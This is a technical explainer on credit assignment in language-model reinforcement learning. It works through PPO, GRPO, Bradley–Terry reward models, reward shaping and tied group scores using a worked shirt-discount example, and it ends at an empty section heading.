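# Credit assignment when whole-response rewards under-specify the reasoning

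## How language models are trained from judgments of whole responses

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece in a very large body of writing. In a later phase, called post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and solve problems. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

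The score usually covers a whole response, and in mathematics and programming it often depends on the final answer alone. A single score doesn't show which lines of reasoning earned it, or whether the reasoning was sound, since a faulty derivation can end in the right number. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each part of a response contributed to the score. The term goes back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who in 1961 described the problem for programs that play games such as chess, where a single win or loss results from a vast number of decisions. Minsky shared his colleague Allen Newell's doubt that "win, lose or draw" alone carries enough information for a program to learn from in a practical amount of time.

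### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*. The agent's *policy* gives each possible action a probability in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, starts with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Rewards arrive constantly, so a bad action soon lowers the reward.

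Text generation fits the same scheme, but with a much sparser reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes it in terms of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. The policy is the language model, and the reward comes once, after the last token. All the text the model generates for one prompt is a *trajectory*, or response. A *step* is a unit of written reasoning larger than a token, such as a line of a derivation.

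Trajectories can be very long. According to Zhang, a typical response is about 500 tokens long for a grade-school word problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If each token counts as an action, a single reward at the end covers about 23,000 actions. Lambert explains that many training methods instead treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward.

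### Scores learned from human comparisons

People can read two explanations of opportunity cost and pick the better one, even though no program can check whether an explanation is clear and helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a numerical score.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one item wins. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂:

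P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them.

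*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the Bradley-Terry model to train agents from human judgments of their behaviour. A person watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one, marked them as equally good, or declined to compare them. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. The paper compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

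For language models, whole responses take the place of the clips. Developers take an existing language model and add a small output layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the text, usually at its last token, into one number. They then adjust this *reward model* to make the following quantity small across many human choices:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response))

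The loss falls as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one. Each comparison records a preference between two complete texts, and the trained reward model gives a complete text a single score.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT and later ChatGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for its reinforcement learning.

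### Scores from an answer checker

Some tasks need no learned judge, because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with such a program. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It lists the primes, adds them one at a time and puts its answer in a box. A simple text search extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Lambert notes that this extraction works however the model reached its answer. For code, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final answer.

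The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 model that Lambert worked on. Its RLVR stage used only about 10,000 prompts. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 made the method central to training reasoning models. It is now one of several methods used in training. Some 2026 recipes use extensive reinforcement learning to produce specialist models for different subjects, then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. Preference-based training is also still widely used.

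A small problem shows what an answer checker does with reasoning. A shirt costs $40. It is 25% off, and a $5 coupon then applies to the reduced price. The buyer pays $25. Suppose the model writes four responses:

| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% of 40 is 10 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 30 − 5 = 25 | 25 | 1 |
| B | 25% of 40 is 15 (false) | 40 − 15 = 25 | The coupon is already counted (false) | 25 | 1 |
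| C | 25% of 40 is 10 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 30 + 5 = 35 (adds the coupon) | 35 | 0 |
| D | 25% off means $25 off (false) | 40 − 25 = 15 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every step of response A is correct. B overstates the discount by $5 and then leaves out the $5 coupon, so its two errors cancel. C makes its only error in the last step. D misreads a percentage as a dollar amount at the start and calculates correctly from there. The checker compares the four final answers (25, 25, 35 and 10) with the correct answer of 25 and returns 1, 1, 0 and 0.

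### The policy gradient and the advantage

Training uses these scores to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The goal is to raise J, the average score of the model's responses. The standard tool is the *policy gradient*, which estimates the direction to move the parameters to increase J.

The model's probability of writing a given response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. Write π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the model gives to token aₜ in state sₜ, and R for the score of the response. A short piece of calculus then gives:

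∇J = average over responses of [ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that would make token aₜ more likely. The same score R multiplies every term in the sum. The score doesn't have to be smooth or break down into parts, so just a 0 or 1 from a checker is enough to train on.

In the shirt problem, training on the raw scores makes every token of A and B more likely, while C and D have no effect because their scores are zero. This works on average, but the estimates are noisy, so practitioners subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected score. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action chosen. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so an equal push on all of them cancels out.

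What remains after the subtraction is an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better a response or an action did than expected. For a single action the formal definition is:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected final score from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected final score after the model takes action a in that state. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a baseline of 0.5, the shirt responses receive +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so training now makes the tokens in C and D less likely.

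### PPO and its learned value function

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the usual algorithm in early RLHF. It draws a batch of responses from the current model and takes several small updates on that batch before drawing another. After the first update the model no longer matches the version that wrote the responses, so PPO tracks the ratio ρₜ between the new and the old probability of each token. For each token it maximizes:

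min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

The clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1. If ε is 0.2 and a token has a positive advantage, PPO stops raising the token's probability once it is 20% higher than it was. Clipping limits how much the probability changes, while the sign of the advantage Aₜ determines whether it rises or falls.

To estimate Aₜ, PPO trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict the final score from the text so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the actual score minus the prediction just before that token. Most working systems instead use generalized advantage estimation, which combines prediction errors over many tokens. The prediction changes as the response unfolds, so different tokens in one response can receive different advantages. PPO therefore includes a form of credit assignment, and its quality depends on how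 good the predictions are. Zhang says that quality is still debated for language models.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on DeepSeek's language model for mathematics, raised two objections to the value function. The value function is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train to predict accurately at every token, because usually only the last token receives a score.

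### GRPO and the single advantage per response

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping and discards the value function. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses. Each response i receives a score rᵢ, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

Aᵢ = [ rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ] / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems) and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems). RLVR uses the same formula with a checker's 0 or 1 as the score, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

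In the shirt problem, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages of A, B, C and D are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Had A alone been correct, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving A an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. A rare success thus counts for more than a common one. Researchers disagree about whether it should. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division by the standard deviation because this step inflates the weight of questions the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In Lambert's view, dropping it weakens the signal from hard questions on which only a few attempts succeed. With or without the division, the method works only if scores differ within the group.

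GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in response i the same advantage, Aᵢ. The original version of the full objective also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a short response weighs more than one in a long response. Clipping and the penalty for drift act on individual tokens. None of these terms depends on whether a step is correct. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each step with a separately trained process reward model.

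In the shirt problem, B's claims that 25% of 40 is 15 and that the coupon is already counted each receive +1, the same as A's correct calculation. C's first two steps are identical to A's but receive −1, the same as D's confusion of percent with dollars.

Zhang calls this uniform treatment a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. Much of its success comes from averaging. Over many samples, responses that begin by working out the discount correctly should reach $25 more often than responses that begin with a false figure, so the correct opening becomes more likely on balance. A group of four responses provides little averaging. A makes the line "25% of 40 is 10" more likely and C makes it less likely, so their effects largely cancel. The false line "25% of 40 is 15" appears only in B, which makes it more likely.

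## What a judgment of a whole response leaves undetermined

A single score for a whole response doesn't determine how much each step contributed, and it contains no information about qualities that the judge or checker did not assess. Both gaps can look like failures of credit assignment. Not knowing how to divide the score among the steps slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. If the score omits the quality of the reasoning, however, it rewards sound and unsound responses equally, and neither more data nor a better division of the score can distinguish them.

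### Many divisions of the same total

If a three-step response scores 1, its step rewards could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each list adds up to 1, so we can't tell from the total which is right. Comparing the response with others that share some of its steps doesn't help either. We can see why from *potential-based shaping*, a way of altering step rewards that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999.

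Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 once the response is complete. Then change the reward for each step as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Step a takes the text from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay, and γ = 1 means no loss. With γ = 1, the new rewards for a whole response add up to:

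Σ r′ = Σ r + Φ(final state) − Φ(prompt) = Σ r − Φ(prompt)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the rewards of all responses to that prompt by the same amount. The differences between those rewards and the Bradley–Terry probabilities therefore stay the same.

In the shirt problem, response C repeats A's first two steps and gets only the third wrong. With a potential of 0 at the prompt, three choices of Φ give these step rewards:

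| Φ after step 1 | Φ after step 2 | Rewards for A | Rewards for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

The totals are 1 and 0 in every row. The last two rows both attribute the error to C's final step but give the shared opening different amounts of credit, and comparing A with C cannot show which amount is right.

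Shaping also accounts for every way that step rewards can differ while giving each complete response the same total. Take two such sets of step rewards. In text generation each state contains its own history, so only one path leads to it. Let Φ(s) be the sum of the differences between the two sets along the path to s. Each step then changes Φ by the difference for that step, and Φ ends at 0 because the totals agree. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result for environments where many paths can lead to one state. Unlimited data on the totals of whole trajectories determine the step rewards up to shaping, apart from steps that can never occur. Unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories leave only one more quantity undetermined, the constant Φ(prompt).

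Shaping never changes the ranking of the responses, so the best policy is the same for every Φ. The training signal is also the same if the learner can calculate it exactly. Shaping lowers the expected remaining score from any state s by Φ(s), whatever the next step is, so Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s) and the advantage Q − V doesn't change.

How the reward is divided among steps matters because real learners estimate advantages from a limited number of samples. With a reward only at the end, a learner has to sample many complete responses before it can find that C's first two steps were good. If Φ(s) equals V(s), the reward for each step becomes r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the step's advantage, so the learner can judge the step at once. A poor division doesn't change which policy is best, but it requires more samples and computation, so a training run with a fixed budget may stop well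 short of that policy.

### Sound and unsound reasoning with the same score

An answer checker gives A and B a score of 1 each, although B reaches $25 through two errors that cancel. A policy that writes A with probability p and B otherwise has an average score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, whatever the value of p. Always writing A and always writing B are therefore both optimal.

Dividing the score exactly among the steps doesn't separate A from B. Under this policy, every state on the way to either answer has an expected score of 1, so each step has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. B's false first line therefore receives the same advantage as A's correct one, and more samples wouldn't change that. Shaping can't help, because it shifts the scores of A and B by the same amount. Only a score that depends on something besides the final answer can rank A above B.

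*The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on inspecting multi-stage processes, gives a general form of this limit. If a learner can read every step but receives a label only for the result, any test of whether one step was valid has to rely on how that step changes the distribution of results. Such a test cannot detect an error that never changes the answer.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does break the tie, though not in favour of sound reasoning. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β:

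π(response) ∝ π_start(response) × exp(R(response)/β)

A and B have the same score R, so the best policy under the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model. If that model wrote A four times as often as B, the best policy does too.

Averaging over many samples can still discourage B's mistakes, because a second error rarely cancels the first. How well this works has to be tested. Averaging won't discourage flaws that don't lower the chance of a correct answer on the training problems.

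A human judge who compares A with B may notice the false lines and prefer A. The score then reflects the reasoning to the extent that the judge read it and cared about it. An overall verdict still combines several qualities into one judgment. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies judges with several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. These judges can prefer either option, call the two equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different way.

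Even with that extra label and unlimited comparisons, the data fully determine only the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, a learner can recover the separate scores, but not which score belongs to which objective or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of separate scores can fit the data equally well. This result holds for one extension of the Bradley–Terry model, but it is a reason for caution when people judge explanations on correctness, soundness and clarity at once. Two explanations with very different strengths can earn the same overall rating, and the comparisons may not show how each did on soundness.

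### Why fragments reveal more than whole responses

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people compared short clips of behaviour. Language model training usually compares complete responses, which removes information about how to divide credit among the steps.

Because a fragment can start and stop anywhere, the amount that shaping adds to its total, Φ(end of fragment) − Φ(start of fragment), differs from one fragment to another. In the table above, the first step of A is worth 0, 1/3 or 1, depending on the division, and the last step is worth 1, 1/3 or 0. A Bradley–Terry judge comparing the two steps would choose the first about 27%, 50% or 73% of the time. Comparing fragments therefore distinguishes between divisions that give the same results in comparisons of whole responses.

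Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward for every step that can occur. The result depends on allowing a wide range of fragments, including fragments of different lengths and the empty fragment. The empty fragment's total reward is 0 by definition, which fixes the zero point of the scale.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons between fragments of equal length do not determine the zero point of the reward. Adding the same amount to every step reward raises both totals equally, so no comparison changes, but the best behaviour can change completely. A robot that loses 1 point per move should reach its goal quickly, because that ends the task, whereas one that gains 1 point per move should never reach it.

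Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge errs more often when two scores are closer, so the error rate reveals the size of the difference. A judge who never errs chooses the better fragment whether the difference is 0.1 or 10, so noiseless comparisons reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues showed that such comparisons never determine the overall scale of the rewards. In some environments, any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero leaves the comparisons the same.

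Knox and colleagues give an example where ranking the outcomes does not determine the best choice. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 points half the time. If winning is worth 11 points, the gamble gains half a point on average, but if winning is worth 9, it loses half a point. A consistent judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, even though the gamble is the better choice only in the first.

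A model with full control over its text would need only the ranking, because it could write the top-ranked response. How much better one response is than another matters when a choice has uncertain results, for instance when an ambitious opening sometimes leads to an excellent answer and sometimes to a poor one. Estimating these differences from the noise in people's judgments is fragile. As Skalse and colleagues stress, it relies heavily on people's errors following exactly the assumed pattern and on each pair being judged many times.

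### Judging by regret instead of summed reward

All these results assume that people value a fragment by adding up the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues dispute this. In their example, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid, and each move has a reward of −1. One fragment shows two moves towards the goal, and another shows two moves away from it. Both sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each one half the time, but most people would surely choose the moves towards the goal.

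Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available:

regret(fragment) = Σ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ] = − Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

The stars mean that the agent acts optimally from then on, so A\* is the optimal advantage. The moves towards the goal have a regret of 0, and the moves away have a regret of 4 because the agent makes two moves the wrong way and needs two more to return. In the regret model, the probability of choosing the first fragment is σ(regret of the second − regret of the first).

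Comparisons based on regret identify the best policy even when judges never err, because a fragment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. Unlimited comparisons show which fragments rank highest, and therefore which actions are optimal in every state.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants compared fragments of a delivery game in which reaching the destination earns 50 points and running into a sheep loses 50. The regret model predicted their choices better than the summed-reward model did, and it led to policies that better matched their interests. But the game is simple enough that a person can see the best route at a glance. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognize optimal behaviour, which is less plausible where people lack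 expertise. For example, a reader of a long proof often can't tell how promising each line was.

A standard reward model is trained to fit a function of each step whose sum over a fragment explains people's choices. If people do judge by regret, that function is the optimal advantage A\*, not the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers then use A\* as a reward.

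Using A\* as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. When each action has only one possible result, as in text generation, A\* equals r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s). This is potential-based shaping with Φ = V\*, which Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out as especially helpful for learning. Each step's reward already accounts for everything that follows, so an agent could take the action with the highest A\* in each state, without reinforcement learning.

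The true A\* has a maximum of exactly 0 in every state, but errors in a learned version can put its maximum slightly above or below 0. If a loop has even a small positive total reward, the agent does best to repeat it and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent finishes even when it shouldn't. In experiments on 30 randomly generated grid tasks, Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including fragments that run past the end of the task, where every reward is 0.

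For whole responses to one prompt, the two accounts of human judgment give identical predictions. The regret of a complete response is V\*(prompt) minus its total reward, so the difference in regret between two responses is the difference in their total rewards. Comparisons of whole responses are therefore safe under either account, but they can't show which is right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect preferences over whole trajectories to reduce the harm from a wrong model of human judgment. They also note that when the current rewards get a preference wrong, the error can be repaired by raising the preferred trajectory's rewards or lowering the other's. Their method favours lowering because they assume that hand-written rewards are usually too high.

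The accounts do differ in multi-turn conversations. Developers usually train a model to maximize the score of each reply and ignore later turns. Knox and colleagues regard this as arbitrary if the score is a reward, since rewards should accumulate over the conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so maximizing it one reply at a time is correct.

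Regret doesn't supply the missing information about reasoning. Suppose the underlying reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. After response D's first line, which confuses percent with dollars, an ideal writer could notice the mistake, correct it and still answer $25. V\* is still 1, so the line has zero regret. The same is true of any error the writer can still correct, so all the regret falls on the wrong final answer. An advantage measured against an ordinary policy gives more information about the steps in between, because such a policy often fails to recover from its mistakes.

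### What learning from totals costs

Jia and colleagues asked how much more data a learner needs under outcome supervision, where it sees only the total reward, than under process supervision, where it sees the reward for every step. Their main theorem concerns offline learning, in which a learner works from a fixed collection of trajectories produced by an earlier policy.

The method has three stages. The learner splits the data in half and uses the first half to find step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in step rewards for the second half. Finally, it runs any algorithm designed for process supervision on the completed data. With n trajectories of H steps each, the error in the estimated average score of any policy π is at most a constant times:

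H^1.5 × √( C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often π takes the action in that state to how often the data-collecting policy did.

Covering single actions requires much less of the data than covering whole trajectories. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the state doesn't record earlier choices, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always takes the first option takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. But the policy's full sequence of choices is 2²⁰ (more than a million) times as likely under the policy as in the data. Earlier analyses of learning from totals depended on ratios for whole sequences, which grow exponentially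 with length.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. Estimated rewards that are 0.5 too high at one step and 0.5 too low at the next still fit the totals perfectly. But a new policy might take the first step without the second, making its estimated reward badly wrong. Jia and colleagues rule this out by considering states that many trajectories pass through. If the error accumulated on the way to such a state varied between paths, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for every path to that state. This makes it a function of the state alone, so it is a potential and does no harm.

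Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H. Their preprint includes this qualification, but the abstract in the ICML proceedings omits it. A similar guarantee holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, with an additional factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards.

A second result concerns learners that can generate continuations from any point and see how they turn out. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy μ, good or bad, works as a process reward. A policy π's total advantage relative to μ equals π's average score minus μ's. Since μ's score is fixed, maximizing π's total advantage is equivalent to maximizing its average score.

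Using Q in place of the advantage can fail. Suppose opening X leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, whatever comes next. Opening Y has two possible continuations, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. The policy μ chooses at random between the openings and between the continuations, so its average score is 0.7. The best plan is Y followed by the continuation that always succeeds.

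| Plan | True score | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then anything | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Y, then the good continuation | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |

Adding up Q-values counts the chance of success again at every step, so a response that reaches a safe position early is rewarded for it more than once. Adding up advantages ranks responses correctly, because each advantage measures only the change in that chance. Jia and colleagues constructed a problem in which the policy that maximizes Q falls short of the best score by at least a third of the maximum.

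### Where totals cost much more

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) makes the polynomial factor more precise. It proves that when step rewards are between 0 and 1, so totals can reach H, a learner that sees only totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy. It also gives an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The hard case in the proof is a simple chain with one state per step, two actions and good coverage, so the difficulty comes from compressing H rewards into one noisy number. The known lower bound for learners that see step rewards is H³/ε². If such learners can achieve that bound, a 100-step task needs about 100 times as many trajectories when only totals are available.

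*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller ratio for a different task, training a verifier to check chains of n steps. Outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many samples for this task. For 20 steps the formula gives 6.7, and the paper's experiment measured the same ratio. Both gaps are polynomial, which is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem.

The gap becomes exponential when the total is the product of the step scores instead of their sum. Ren and Xie examine this case, in which a task succeeds only if every step succeeds. If each step has one right option out of two, a random trajectory of H steps succeeds with probability 1/2^H, so nearly all the data are uninformative failures. Ren and Xie's bound implies that a learner needs at least 2¹⁸ trajectories, about 262,000, to come within 1/8 of the best policy on a 20-step task. If every step were labeled, a handful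 of trajectories would show which option was right at each step.

This case resembles a proof in which one bad line invalidates the whole. It would fit the theorem of Jia and colleagues if the reward for the entire proof came at the last step, because the total would still be a sum of per-step rewards, with all but the last equal to zero. But the last state would then have to record every earlier step, and good coverage would require data on whole trajectories.

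In a language model, each action is a token and the state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. Process supervision faces the same condition, so the formal comparison between process and outcome supervision still holds, but the exponential improvement over earlier analyses disappears. For ordinary text generation, the theorem gives little reason to expect that learning from total rewards will require few samples.

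Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. They found that totals are again nearly as good as step rewards under a suitable coverage condition, though they require roughly H times as many attempts. They also constructed a two-step problem with d features that a learner can solve in about d²/ε² attempts if it sees step rewards, but the number of attempts grows exponentially in d if it sees only totals.

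Chen and colleagues fit the reward model and the value function together. They show that fitting the reward model first and then using it to guide exploration can fail however many samples the learner collects, because the learner may never visit the states that would correct the reward model's mistake.

None of these theorems covers reasoning that the score omits. Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, R = Σ r\*(s, a). If r\* includes a penalty for false statements, B's total is lower than A's, and the learner has a difference to recover. But an answer checker records 1 for both. The method can only divide that score among the steps, so the rewards it reconstructs for B's steps add up to the same total as A's. Jia and colleagues say one attraction of process supervision is that it can correct a model that makes an error midway but still reaches the right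 answer. Their equivalence covers that benefit only if the recorded total already includes a penalty for the error.

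## What happens when responses tie on the final score

An answer checker that returns only 0 or 1 gives many responses the same score. GRPO learns from score differences within a group of responses to the same prompt. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, there are no differences to learn from. In a mixed group, training favours the correct responses over the wrong ones but treats all the correct ones alike.

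### Unanimous groups and mixed groups

Suppose all eight responses to a prompt score 1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so GRPO's formula, which divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, gives 0/0. As Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), standard implementations then set the advantage to zero. The same happens if all eight score 0.

When all responses in a group get the same final score, every token has zero advantage, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still acts on it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this with 190 problems that a small model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

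In a mixed group with k correct responses out of G, GRPO's formula simplifies to:

A(correct) = √((G − k)/k)  and  A(wrong) = −√(k/(G − k))

The table gives the results for groups of eight, with and without the division by the standard deviation:

| Correct responses | Advantages with division (correct, wrong) | Advantages without division (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 |
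| 4 of 8 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

When seven responses are correct and one is wrong, every token of a correct response receives +0.38 and every token of the wrong one receives −2.65, regardless of the quality of the individual steps.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, estimated how often GRPO misdirects credit. They sampled 500 problems from MATH and had a language model judge each step of the responses without seeing whether the final answer was right. GRPO would reward the 6.6% of steps in correct responses that the model judged wrong, and penalize the 51.5% of steps in wrong responses that it judged right.

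Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the total effect of a mixed group on the model. For scores of 0 and 1, the first update on a prompt is:

update = σ × (average of ∇ log π over correct responses − average of ∇ log π over wrong responses)

Here σ = √(k(G − k))/G is the standard deviation of the scores. The update depends on the correct responses only through their average, so it contains no comparison between one correct response and another.

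The formula also qualifies the objection behind Dr. GRPO, repeated in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the largest individual advantages in groups where nearly all responses get the same score, but the whole update is still largest for an even split. If the two averages differ by the same amount in each case, a 7–1 group produces an update about 66% as large as a 4–4 group does, compared with 44% without the division.

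Bay and Yearick simulated the consequences with 6,000 artificial prompts, each represented by a single adjustable parameter. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation used no language model, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't show how real training would turn out.

### How often groups tie

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that all G responses are correct is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore:

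P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of a correct answer | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so responses to a prompt with a 5% success rate tie as often as responses to one with a 95% success rate. As a model improves on a hard prompt, ties become rarer until its success rate reaches 50%, then more common. A model that has mastered most of its training problems therefore gets little signal from them.

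Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce a unanimous group. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figure, 43%. Even with groups of 64, 17% would be unanimous.

Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as unanimous at any group size, but 64 identical results don't prove that. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

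Ties are also common in training. In one GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight, Yu and colleagues found groups with no variation in score in 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such groups 28% to 45% of the time across six models, with the lowest rate in the largest model. It calls the resulting loss of signal *advantage collapse*.

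He and colleagues also compared 245 training setups and found that those with more collapse in the first 100 steps tended to have lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.785). But the setups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, all of which could affect both early collapse and final accuracy. Early collapse is a useful warning sign, but the correlation doesn't show how much removing it would improve a run's accuracy.

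### Ties in human comparisons

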